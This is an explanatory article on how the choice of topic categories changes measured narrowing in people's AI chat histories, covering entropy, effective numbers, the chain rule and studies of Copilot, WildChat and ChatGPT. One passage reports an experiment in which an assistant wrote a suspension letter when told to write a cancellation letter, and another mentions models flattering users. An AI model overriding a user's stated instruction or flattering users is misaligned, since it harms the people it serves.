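# How the choice of topic representation changes measured narrowing in AI chat histories

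## What topic entropy measures in a chat history

Topic entropy measures how widely one person's conversations with an AI assistant spread over different subjects. It is zero when every conversation has the same topic, and it rises as the person divides their conversations more evenly among more topics. Researchers compute it for successive stretches of a chat history to see whether people bring the assistant a narrower range of subjects after months or years of use. Chat histories aren't already sorted by topic, so the researcher has to choose a rule for sorting them. This rule is called the topic representation, and two reasonable choices can give opposite trends for the same person.

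The entropy formula comes from information theory. Ecologists adopted it to describe the variety of species in a place, and much of the advice on interpreting it comes from them.

### Why researchers look for narrowing

A chat history records what a user typed, what the assistant answered, and when. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gathered the histories of 300 people who each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. The average participant had about 461 conversations of six exchanges each, over 714 days. The standard deviation was 531 conversations, larger than the average, so a few people had far longer histories than the rest.

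Over the same years, assistants began to remember their users. According to OpenAI's June 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory started in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, and in April 2025 a background process began drawing on past chats as well. The newest version has to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. On some plans, ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual users of its assistant Claude, on both free and paid plans. Users have limited control over what assistants store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT's memories, attributes most changes to the system and few to users' requests.

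Memory tends to make answers more alike. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with several valid answers, reports a widespread drop in response diversity across six language models (the programs behind AI assistants) and five kinds of memory. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, answers to related questions clustered more tightly with memory than without it. An assistant's picture of a user can also override what the user now wants. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 participants. When the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation letter it was instructed to write, 75.0% of participants sent it, including 11 who still intended to cancel.

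All of this evidence concerns what assistants produce, not whether users then ask about fewer things. The second question matters partly because of lock-in, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent. The paper treats a loss of diversity as the early, observable sign of lock-in. It is about the beliefs of a whole population, though, and a person who keeps returning to the same few subjects is at most a small-scale analogue.

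People may well also broaden their range of topics. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may learn over time how many things a language model is good for. Habit could also produce repetition without memory. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that users' ways of phrasing requests form in as few as three to five sessions and recur long afterwards. That result is about wording, and may not hold for topics.

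### From messages to a number

The measurement has six steps, and each leaves something open.

1. Divide the messages into units. A unit can be a single message, a conversation as the app stores it, or everything the person typed in one sitting.
2. Give each unit a topic. The topics can come from a list written in advance, from a program that groups similar texts, or from a language model that names the subject in its own words. They can be as broad as "science" or as narrow as "protein folding".
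3. Group the units into windows, the stretches of history that will each receive one entropy value. Some researchers use calendar months, others quarters of each person's history or blocks with a fixed number of conversations.
4. Count the units under each topic and divide by the total. A conversation about both visas and vaccinations may count once, under its main topic, or partly under each.
5. Compute the entropy. The simplest method puts the observed shares straight into the formula, which gives values that are too low on average when a window holds few conversations. Corrected estimators exist.
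6. Compare the windows. This can mean the first against the last or a trend line through all of them, for each person separately or for an average.

One complete set of such choices is a specification. With only two options at each step there are already 64 of them.

### Entropy, effective topics and the plain count

Suppose that one window of a person's history holds 20 conversations: 10 about programming, 5 about cooking, 3 about travel, 1 about health and 1 about music. The shares are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. Topic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares,

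H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. The five terms are 0.3466, 0.3466, 0.2846, 0.1498 and 0.1498, so H = 1.277. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

Topic entropy measures uncertainty about the topic of a conversation drawn at random. Someone trying to guess the topic might ask "programming?", then "cooking?", then "travel?", then "health?". If this takes one question for ten of the 20 conversations, two for five, three for three and four for the last two, the average is 1.85 questions. No sequence of yes/no questions that identifies the topic can average fewer than the entropy of the same shares, which is 1.84 with base-two logarithms.

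Entropy measures uncertainty, which makes it an awkward scale for judging how much someone has narrowed. Jost points out in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as a community of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (2.77 nats compared with 2.08). Similarly, a person who went from sixteen equally used topics to eight would lose half of their range, but their entropy would fall by only 25%.

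Jost's remedy is to convert entropy into the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy, which for Shannon entropy is exp(H). Applied to topics, this is the effective number of topics, and in the example it is exp(1.277) = 3.59. The person used five topics, but so unevenly that their entropy matches that of someone who divides conversations evenly among about 3.6. This conversion also makes differences in entropy easier to interpret. A fall of 0.69 nats (ln 2) halves the effective number whatever the starting point, and a fall of 0.1 nats lowers it by about 10%.

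The plain count of distinct topics belongs to the same family. Ecologists call its members Hill numbers, and one formula covers them:

ᵠD = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The order q sets how much weight common topics get relative to rare ones. At q = 0 every topic that occurs counts equally, so the result is the number of topics, 5 in the example. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H), which weighs each topic exactly by its share. At q = 2 it becomes 1/Σpᵢ². The sum of squares is the chance that two conversations, drawn independently, share a topic. In the example it is 0.34, which gives 2.94 effective topics of order 2. When all topics are equally common, every order gives the number of topics.

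Real chat histories cover topics unevenly, so entropy can rise at one order and fall at another. The table compares the window above with two possible later windows of the same size.

| Window | Conversations per topic | Distinct topics (q = 0) | Topic entropy, nats | Effective number of topics (q = 1) | Order 2 (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.277 | 3.59 | 2.94 |
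| Later, evenly spread | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Later, one dominant topic | 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.778 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

The number of distinct topics shows that the person narrowed in the second row and stayed the same in the third, while topic entropy shows that they broadened in the second and narrowed sharply in the third. Both results are correct. They differ because a single conversation about music is enough to keep music in the count but barely changes the entropy.

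Some changes don't affect any of these numbers. If the person replaces all five subjects with new ones in the same proportions, H stays at 1.277. Order within a window has no effect either, so ten conversations about programming followed by ten about cooking have the same entropy as twenty that alternate between the two. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, applies entropy to users' purposes. Because entropy doesn't depend on order, the study also measures the probability that consecutive exchanges have the same purpose and the variety of switches between purposes.

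### One person's range and everyone's

People differ widely in how many topics they bring to a chatbot. Among 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) describes one whose queries fall into only 4 main topic clusters and another with more than 20. A low entropy value therefore doesn't show narrowing unless it is compared with the same person's earlier values.

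Pooling users' conversations can hide narrowing within individual histories. Take two users with 12 conversations each, both spread evenly over programming, cooking, travel and health. Each user has 4 effective topics, and so does the pool of 24 conversations. A year later, the first user divides 12 conversations evenly among programming, statistics and electronics, and the second divides 12 evenly among cooking, travel and health. Each user now has 3 effective topics, with entropy down from 1.386 nats to 1.099, while the pool has 6, with entropy up to 1.792 nats. A researcher looking only at the pool would report that use had become more diverse, even though both users had narrowed.

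When people grow more alike, each person's range of topics can widen while the pooled range narrows. If one user starts out split evenly between programming and statistics and the other between cooking and travel, each has 2 effective topics and the pool has 4. If both then move to an even mix of programming, cooking and health, each rises to 3 and the pool falls to 3.

Ecologists call the diversity of the average community alpha and that of the pool gamma. Jost shows that with Shannon entropy, alpha × beta = gamma, where beta measures how distinct the communities are. In the first example, 4 × 1 = 4 becomes 3 × 2 = 6, and in the second, 2 × 2 = 4 becomes 3 × 1 = 3. In research on news recommendation, *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) makes a similar distinction between intra-user diversity, the variety in what one person reads, and inter-user diversity, the difference between what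 two people read.

Jost's rule is to average the entropies first and then take the exponential. Suppose one user has a single topic and another spreads evenly over 16 other topics, and both users count equally. The average of their effective numbers of topics is 8.5, but the pool's effective number is only 8, so the average user would appear to have a wider range than both users combined. Averaging the entropies first gives 4, which is below the pool's 8, as it should be. If raw conversations are pooled without weighting users equally, the heaviest users count most.

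Trends in real populations can also come from changes in who the members are. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced the population-level trends on Microsoft's Bing Copilot mainly to newcomers with different habits, while individual users changed much less.

### Topics and viewpoints

Topic entropy depends only on each topic's share of conversations. It does not show whether a person who keeps asking about the same wide range of subjects is encountering fewer opinions on each.

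Researchers on news recommendation have long distinguished topic diversity from viewpoint diversity. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) describes topic diversity as a way to acquaint readers with subjects new to them, and viewpoint diversity as the range of perspectives on one subject. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between an article's topic and its framing, the angle from which it presents that topic. In a small example that scores both kinds of variety together on a scale from 0 to 1, a list of articles with varied topics and uniform framing scores 0.33, one with uniform topics and varied framing scores 0.42, and one that varies both scores 0.75. Someone who measured only topics would miss the variety in the second list.

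Simulations by Qiu and colleagues show, in an extreme case, that opinions can collapse while topic entropy stays flat. They had a language model play 100 people with stated beliefs on a single question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had access to everyone's beliefs, and then revised their own. On all four questions tested, the group converged near one end of the scale of opinion. Topic entropy would have been zero throughout, because each simulation had only one topic. The simulated people had a preset level of trust in the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how often real users converge.

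Topic entropy can also fall while a user meets more viewpoints. If someone spends a winter asking the assistant for every side of one historical controversy, their topic entropy will fall steeply, yet they may well have met more viewpoints than in the whole previous year.

### Conflicting results

Studies of real chat histories disagree about whether people's topics narrow or broaden over time. Hicke and Tomlinson counted 10–30% fewer distinct purposes and subject areas per Bing Copilot user over time, but found no significant change among the most active users of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Karnam and colleagues found rising Shannon diversity among their ChatGPT participants, and Qiu and colleagues found both rises and falls in WildChat. These studies use different people's conversations and measure them differently, so the conflict could come from the people, the measurement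 or both.

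## How the number of topics can reverse the result

The choice of granularity, or how finely a study divides subjects, could produce such a conflict by itself. If one researcher sorts conversations into "programming" and "cooking" and another sorts them into "spreadsheet formulas" and "rye bread", they can find opposite trends in the same history without either making a mistake. The chain rule for entropy shows when this happens.

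### The chain rule

Suppose that every conversation has two labels, a broad subject such as cooking and a subtopic within it such as bread. Let Pₖ be the share of conversations in subject k, and rₖⱼ the share of that subject's conversations that fall under its subtopic j. If half of a person's conversations are about cooking and a fifth of those are about bread, bread makes up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the history. In general, a subtopic's share of the whole is Pₖrₖⱼ, and the entropy formula gives

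H(subtopics) = −Σₖ Σⱼ Pₖrₖⱼ ln(Pₖrₖⱼ).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the expression splits in two:

H(subtopics) = −Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ (Σⱼ rₖⱼ) − Σₖ Pₖ Σⱼ rₖⱼ ln rₖⱼ.

Within each subject the shares rₖⱼ add up to 1, so the bracket drops out. What remains is the chain rule:

H(subtopics) = H(subjects) + Σₖ PₖHₖ,

where Hₖ is the entropy of the subtopics within subject k. Entropy over fine topics equals entropy over broad topics plus the average entropy within each broad topic, with each broad topic weighted by its share of conversations.

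The second term can't be negative, so a person's subtopic entropy is never lower than their subject entropy. But the two can trend in opposite directions over time, because the change in subtopic entropy is the change in subject entropy plus the change in the within-subject average. This happens when the within-subject average moves in the opposite direction from subject entropy and by a larger amount.

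With effective numbers, the sum becomes a product. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach*, gives the example of a community with two equally common genera, one with 45 equally common species and the other with 5. The effective number of species is 2 × √(45 × 5) = 30, although the community has 50 species. The same calculation works for subjects and subtopics. According to *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025), a paper on measuring segregation, Shannon entropy is the only continuous diversity index that obeys the chain rule, apart from the choice of unit. Plain topic counts can also show opposite trends at two levels, but their change doesn't split into two parts that add up this way.

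The chain rule requires nesting, meaning each subtopic belongs to exactly one subject. Descriptions that don't nest can still show different trends. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, users' phrasing soon settled, but they kept bringing new tasks. Phrasings aren't a coarser version of tasks, so the chain rule doesn't connect the two trends.

### Broader and narrower at once

A person might have 40 conversations in an early window and 40 in a late one. The early conversations cover 2 broad subjects, each with 10 subtopics of 2 conversations. The late ones cover 5 broad subjects, each with 2 subtopics of 4 conversations. The table gives each entropy in nats, with the effective number in brackets.

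| Term | Early | Late | Change, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of broad subjects | 0.693 (2) | 1.609 (5) | +0.916 |
| Average entropy within a subject | 2.303 (10) | 0.693 (2) | −1.609 |
| Entropy of subtopics | 2.996 (20) | 2.303 (10) | −0.693 |

With broad subjects, the person's range has grown two and a half times. With subtopics, it has halved.

This could be someone who started out with two interests, say programming and history, and asked about ten different things in each. A year later, the same person also uses the assistant for cooking (weekday dinners and bread), health (sleep and running) and travel (flights and hotels), with just those two recurring needs in each area. Programming and history have shrunk to two subtopics each as well. The person now uses the assistant in more areas of life but explores each one less.

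The effective number of subjects can also fall while the effective number of subtopics rises, even if the person's habits within each subject stay the same. Suppose someone has 40 conversations about programming, spread evenly over 8 subtopics, and 40 about cooking, spread evenly over 2. Later they have 64 about programming and 16 about cooking, with the same even spread within each. The effective number of subjects falls from 2 to 1.65, but the effective number of subtopics rises from 8 to 10. The average entropy within a subject rises only because programming, the more varied subject, now has more weight, so a rise in that average doesn't prove that the person has explored any subject more widely.

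Economists use the same two-level split. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) describes how Frenken and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure "unrelated variety" and a decomposition by groups to measure "related variety", and criticizes the approach because someone has to define the groups beforehand. Chat histories have the same problem, because a subtopic such as "low-salt recipes" could belong under cooking or health. Moving it from one to the other doesn't affect the subtopic entropy, but it changes how much of that entropy lies between subjects and how much within them.

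### The AbemaTV study

*Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity* (Kakiuchi, Toriumi and colleagues, 2018) found opposite trends in the real viewing histories of people using AbemaTV, a Japanese streaming service with channels and a broadcast schedule. AbemaTV had no recommender system, so the researchers could study how people's viewing changes when they choose for themselves.

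The researchers started with 45,556 people who registered on two days in the summer of 2017, when the service showed matches of a young star of shogi, or Japanese chess. They kept the 891 (about 2%) who watched on more than 30 days between June and October and at least once in October. They counted a programme as watched after five minutes. To give people time to learn how the service worked, they dropped everything from the day of registration and each viewer's first ten programmes. They then compared each viewer's next ten programmes with their last ten.

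Kakiuchi and colleagues represented each programme as a list of 100 numbers, computed from who had watched it, so that programmes with similar audiences lay close together. For example, the five programmes nearest to one episode of the sitcom *Full House* were all episodes from the same season. The researchers measured variety in each block of ten programmes in two ways. The first was average pairwise distance, the mean distance between every two programmes in the block. For the second, they grouped 20,787 programmes into 20 clusters, a number based on the service's own categories, and computed the entropy of the clusters in each block.

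Average pairwise distance fell from 0.5058 to 0.4745, while cluster entropy rose from 0.3807 to 0.4357 (both p < 0.001). The gain in entropy was clear when the researchers used few clusters, but it kept shrinking as they added more. They concluded that viewers had spread out over more areas but had become narrower within each.

The chain rule applies because the researchers used hierarchical clustering, in which larger clusters split into smaller ones. If the gain shrinks as clusters split, the average entropy within the larger clusters fell. But some of this fall was unavoidable. If every programme were its own cluster, any block of ten different programmes would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and the gain would be zero. Ten programmes that cover more clusters also leave fewer programmes per cluster. The shrinking gain is therefore weak evidence that viewers lost interest in variety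 within an area. The fall in average pairwise distance is better evidence because that measure has no such limit.

The rise in entropy was also small. If the logarithms are natural, the effective number of clusters rose from 1.46 to 1.55, out of a possible 10 for ten programmes. (With base-two logarithms, it rose from 1.30 to 1.35.) A viewer with nine programmes in one cluster and one in another has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a viewer with eight and two has 0.500. The average entropy was between these values at both the start and the end. It could be this low because viewers stuck to one kind of programme, or because one cluster covered much of the schedule.

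Kakiuchi and colleagues also suspected that programmes spanning several clusters, such as a talk show about sport, politics and gossip, broaden viewing. They ranked viewers by the most mixed programme each had watched, and compared the top 300 with the bottom 300. Entropy rose by 0.1308 in the top group and by 0.0218 in the bottom group. The difference fits their hypothesis, but people who watch more programmes are more likely to come across a very mixed one, so the groups may have differed in how much they watched.

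### Is the broad view the right one?

Kakiuchi and colleagues argue that researchers should usually measure diversity from the broad perspective. For example, they say that someone who follows news about many parties before an election has more diverse knowledge than someone who follows a single party on many topics.

This is a good reason to choose categories that fit the question, but the example could support using more clusters just as well as fewer. Political party is quite a fine division of a television schedule. With only 20 clusters for everything from football to sitcoms, all election coverage might fall into the same cluster, and a viewer who followed one party would then get the same entropy as one who followed them all.

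Neither measure supports the researchers' further inference that people left to their own choices are less likely to become fragmented and polarized. Fragmentation is a difference between people, and two viewers can each widen their range without watching any of the same programmes. The sample is also a reason for caution, because these people joined the service to watch shogi and many may have started with unusually narrow viewing. That would make some broadening likely even if viewers in general don't broaden their range. The researchers note that five months is a limited period and that friends may have influenced what people watched.

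How finely to divide chat histories into topics depends on what the researcher is worried about. Broad subjects are the natural choice for studying whether people stop using an assistant for whole areas of life. Subtopics are better for studying whether they stop exploring within a field, because people can ask about more subjects while exploring each one less. A physicist who asks about 20 branches of physics has only one broad subject, but few people would call their questions narrow in every sense.

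Often the best solution is to report both terms of the chain rule. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) does this for ecological communities that fall short of their potential diversity. It splits the shortfall in entropy into a part between groups of species and a part within them, and suggests reporting the effective number as well. The split helps distinguish the loss of a whole group from the dominance of a few species within surviving groups. For a chat history, it would help distinguish a person who has dropped a subject from one who keeps asking the same few things about it.

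### Too few topics and too many

Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of topics present. That number can't exceed the number of topics in the scheme or the number of conversations in the window. When the scheme has extremely few or extremely many topics, one of these limits determines the result, whatever the person does. The next table adds both extremes to the example of the person with 40 conversations in each window.

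| Division | Effective topics, early | Effective topics, late | Change, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic for everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad subjects | 2 | 5 | +0.916 |
| Subtopics | 20 | 10 | −0.693 |
| Every conversation its own topic | 40 | 40 | 0 |

As the number of topics increases, the result changes from no trend to a rise, then to a fall, and then back to no trend. A study that used only one of these rows could report any of the three results, depending on the row.

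With very few topics, most changes happen inside a topic, where they don't affect entropy. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this effect in a classification of language models' responses, where reducing five categories to three lowered entropy by 0.15–0.22 nats. It also combined helpful responses that matched the intended values with those that didn't, so the measure no longer detected problems such as flattery of the user.

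A coarse division can also affect some people more than others. De Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026), in *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, discuss conflicting findings on whether men's or women's visits to places have higher entropy. Studies that used phone companies' call records found higher entropy for men, while those that used surveys and satellite positioning found higher entropy for women. De Sojo and colleagues suggest that call records, which locate people less precisely, may undercount the places women visit, because women tend to travel shorter distances. In their data, women made 12.98% more visits than men within 4 kilometres. A topic list could similarly undercount the topics of a person whose interests are closely related. If their later questions are about six areas of medicine and the list has only "health", those questions all count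 as one topic.

With very many topics, almost every conversation becomes its own topic, and entropy approaches ln n, where n is the number of conversations in the window. If someone has 40 conversations in one window and 20 in the next, their entropy falls by 0.693 nats, just as it would if they had given up half of their topics. When the number of conversations stays the same, even a large change in range barely shows. Suppose a person picks topics at random from 1,000 equally likely ones. In 40 conversations they will touch on 39.2 different topics on average. If they later pick from only 500, the average falls by less than 2%, to 38.5.

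Research on recommender systems shows the same ceiling effect. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) reports that finer item categories tend to raise diversity scores and that the gaps between systems shrink as the number of categories grows. The variance of one diversity score across systems was 0.0360 on the shopping dataset Diginetica and 0.0133 on the music dataset Nowplaying, which has finer categories. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. It is consistent with a ceiling effect, though, because scores that are all near the maximum can't differ much.

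Fine categories are also harder to apply consistently. In the study of model responses, the three-category scheme reached 96.8% accuracy, while a seven-category scheme reached only 89.1% because the people labelling the responses disagreed more often. The seven-category scheme also did not separate responses by entropy any better. More topics may therefore add labelling errors without adding information.

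At the finest level, that of single words, variety can increase greatly while the range of meaning shrinks. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had copies of language models talk to one another and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the number of different words Phi-4 used rose about 36-fold, while the distance in meaning between later stretches of a conversation and its opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. These are machine conversations, and the highest setting is extreme, but they show why a larger vocabulary in someone's chats would be poor evidence of a wider range of topics.

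### Normalised entropy

The maximum entropy depends on the number of topics, so researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1. Only one of the two ways to do this is safe for measuring narrowing.

The safe version of normalisation divides by ln K, where K is the number of topics in the scheme and is the same for every window. Dividing both windows' scores by the same positive number can't change the direction of a trend or its percentage size. With a list of 500 subtopics, the score for the person in the worked example falls from 2.996/6.215 = 0.482 to 2.303/6.215 = 0.371, which is the same 23% fall as before normalisation.

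*The Well-Being Palette* (2026), a study in which workers reflected on their well-being by choosing from 72 words, used unnormalised entropy for its main analyses. According to the paper, dividing by ln 72 would rescale the values but would not by itself correct for windows in which people had unequal opportunities to choose words.

Normalised values from schemes with different numbers of topics aren't comparable either. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, considers communities in which the effective number of species is always half of the actual number. Their normalised entropy is 0.50 with 4 species, 0.67 with 8, 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. Switching from 4 topics to 512 could therefore produce a much higher value for someone whose effective number of topics was still half of the total.

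The risky version divides entropy by ln S, where S is the number of topics observed in that window. Ecologists call the result Pielou's J and use it to measure evenness, or how equally common the species are. Since S can change from window to window, J can fall while entropy rises. *Evenness indices once again* (Kvålseth, 2015) compares two distributions that show this if each is treated as a window of 20 conversations.

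| Measure | Early: 15 and 5 conversations | Late: 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy, nats | 0.562 | 1.228 |
| Effective number of topics | 1.75 | 3.41 |
| Entropy divided by ln 20 (a fixed list of 20 topics) | 0.188 | 0.410 |
| Entropy divided by ln S (2 topics, then 5) | 0.811 | 0.763 |

The effective number of topics almost doubles, and the version with a fixed divisor also rises. But J, in the last row, falls from 0.811 to 0.763, so a researcher who used it to measure range would report narrowing. If the two windows came in the opposite order, J would rise, and the researcher would miss a real narrowing from five topics to two.

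J instead measures how equally a person uses the topics they use at all. Kvålseth considers it misleading even for that purpose. Each of the two distributions lies exactly halfway between complete dominance by one topic and a perfectly even spread, so in Kvålseth's view a good index of evenness would be 0.50 for both.

J is 1 whenever people use all their topics equally. *The use of spatial information in entropy measures* (2017) points out that normalised entropy can't distinguish 2 equally common categories from 5 or 20. In the worked example, J is 1 in both windows for both subjects and subtopics, so it doesn't reflect the rise from 2 subjects to 5 or the fall from 20 subtopics to 10.

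Dividing entropy by ln S does not fully remove the influence of the number of topics. De Sojo and colleagues tested this with records of the places that 543,155 smartphone users visited. The number of different places and the number of visits together explained 90.7% of the variation in unnormalised entropy between people. In simulations, normalised entropy still depended on the number of places, especially when that number was small. Comparing people with similar numbers of places and visits worked better. The difference in entropy between women and men shrank from 5.16% to 0.95%, and the overall difference between commuters and non-commuters became negligible. They warn that comparisons over time carry the same risk, since entropy may change because people visit new places, not because they divide their visits differently.

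J is also unstable. In *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, Alroy (2025) took 3,095 inventories of trees and animals and randomly redrew the species counts in each, with replacement. The correlation between the original and redrawn values was 0.947 for the effective number of species but only 0.793 for J. Alroy then paired inventories that had similar numbers of rare species. Across these pairs, the correlation between the two inventories' values was 0.630 for the effective number of species but only 0.090 for J.

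## Fixed topic lists

One way to keep granularity constant is to write the list of topics before the analysis and assign every conversation to a topic on it. With this fixed taxonomy, one person's conversations from January and another's from December are sorted into the same categories, so a difference between them can't come from a change in the list. It can still come from where the boundaries between topics are set and from the program that assigns the conversations. Microsoft's lists for Bing Copilot and OpenAI's list for ChatGPT show how both can matter.

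### Writing and applying a list

The Copilot lists originated in *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to draft the categories. The researchers started with 9,592 Copilot conversations from August to October 2023 and set aside 40% of them for checks. The model summarized each of the others in about a sentence, drafted a list from a batch of 200 summaries, and revised it using further batches. The researchers chose the granularity by telling the model to produce 10 categories for intents, meaning what users were trying to do, and 25 for subject domains. They then edited the lists by hand for clarity.

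Hicke and Tomlinson based their lists closely on these. Their 9 intents are website navigation, information lookup, information gathering, translation or conversion, summarization, analysis, image creation, text generation and open-ended discovery. Their 30 domains include biology, food and drink, law and politics, and "other". They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each conversation together with the list and a definition of every category. The model wrote a one-sentence explanation and then chose a single label. The definitions matter more than the category names. For example, "Professional writing and editing" covers texts for academic purposes, so a thesis belongs there but an office memo has no obvious place.

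*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) adapts its topic list from a classifier that OpenAI's research teams already used. The list has 24 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Writing | Editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing or communication; translation; arguments or summaries; fiction |
| Practical Guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
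| Technical Help | Mathematical calculation; data analysis; computer programming |
| Multimedia | Creating an image; analysing an image; other media |
| Seeking Information | Specific information; products to buy; recipes |
| Self-Expression | Small talk; feelings and relationships; role play and games |
| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

OpenAI calls these categories topics, but in its published prompt it asks the classifier, GPT-5-mini, which "capability" the user is interested in. The list therefore mixes subjects, such as cooking, with tasks, such as translation. The classifier labels single messages instead of whole conversations, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

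OpenAI still uses the broad groups in its public statistics, which *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026. Using a newer classifier with 53 categories, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many distinct tasks as in their first 28 days. This count is cumulative and can't fall, so the increase isn't strong evidence of broadening. Someone who uses six categories in the first month and then only two a month, both new each time, will reach twelve after three more months, although their monthly range has shrunk by two-thirds.

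### Agreement with human labels

To check GPT-4's labels, Wan and colleagues had three people label each of 400 English conversations and took the majority view. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of conversations on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between GPT-4 and the human majority it was 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for domain. The people agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.56 and 0.62. The shorter list was the harder one, probably because judging what someone wants takes more interpretation than recognizing a subject.

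The domain kappa of 0.70 may be too high. Wan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 matched the human domain label in 63.8% of the same 400 conversations. Kappa can't exceed the share of labels that match, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison.

Agreement was much worse when the labellers could choose every category that applied. Kappa for an exact match between GPT-4 and the human majority fell to 0.27 for intent and 0.10 for domain, because GPT-4 assigned more labels than people did. A study that divides each conversation among all its labels could therefore find a wider range of topics just because the model assigns extra labels.

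None of these figures applies directly to Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier, which used a different model, slightly different lists and later conversations. They cite the 0.57 and 0.70 from the earlier work, but their own human check covered only a separate classifier that judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task. The accuracy of their intent and domain labels is therefore unknown, and labelling errors can raise or lower measured variety.

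Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels on conversations from WildChat. According to a review titled *How People Use ChatGPT* on the website Thoughtful Technologist, they used only 149 conversations, and the human labellers' agreement on topics had a kappa of 0.46. Some disagreement is likely when a list mixes tasks and subjects, because a request to translate a recipe could reasonably count as translation or as cooking.

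### Fewer distinct subjects on Bing Copilot

To study people who seemed new to Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at users of the English-language interface between April and September 2024 and left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with at least 50, because most people were active on only a few days and a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. The sample had 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations, or about 68 per person.

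The researchers classed users with 1–10 active days as low-activity, those with 11–25 as middle-activity and those with 26 or more as high-activity. They numbered each person's active days in order, dropped any after the fiftieth and divided the rest into quarters. Someone with 20 active days has quarters of five active days each, whether those five days fell within a week or over two months. This part of the analysis excluded people with fewer than four active days. The researchers then counted the distinct intents and domains in each quarter and compared each person's first quarter with their last.

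Both counts fell by about 10–30% in all three groups. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which people try many uses at first and later keep to fewer. This explanation is plausible, but the counts don't show why people dropped a subject.

Narrowing may look smaller when measured by topic entropy than by a count of distinct domains, because entropy barely changes when someone drops a subject they rarely asked about. The count also tends to fall when a quarter contains fewer conversations, even if the person's interests stay the same.

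The study also found that the average share of conversations in each domain changed little over users' histories. This is consistent with the narrowing, because average shares can hide individual narrowing, just as pooled conversations can. Suppose three people each divide their conversations evenly among travel, sport and cooking. If each then drops a different subject and divides their conversations evenly between the other two, the average shares remain one-third each, although everyone has gone from three subjects to two.

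### The same lists in WildChat

When Hicke and Tomlinson used the same lists and the same model on WildChat, they found that the number of distinct intents and domains rose over time among low- and middle-activity users and didn't change significantly among the most active. The lists alone can't explain the reversal, so some difference between the two datasets must have contributed.

Copilot and WildChat had very different users. Copilot was a mainstream product, while WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models, through a site for AI developers, if they let their conversations be shared. Among low-activity users, programming and creative writing made up 36.1% of WildChat conversations but only 8.6% of Copilot conversations. Even the average WildChat user's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional users.

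This difference affects how well the list can detect change. Copilot users asked more about travel, food, shopping and cars, which the list divides among several domains, so users who stop asking about one of these usually lose a domain. A WildChat user who is writing two novels and gives one up still has "creative writing and editing", so their number of domains doesn't change. The same 30 categories are in effect coarser for people whose interests fall mostly within one or two of them.

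The Copilot data covers six months, while the WildChat analysis runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Over the longer period, improved models may have given people more reasons to try new things. WildChat also identifies people by IP address instead of by login or cookie, and some of its prompts are automated.

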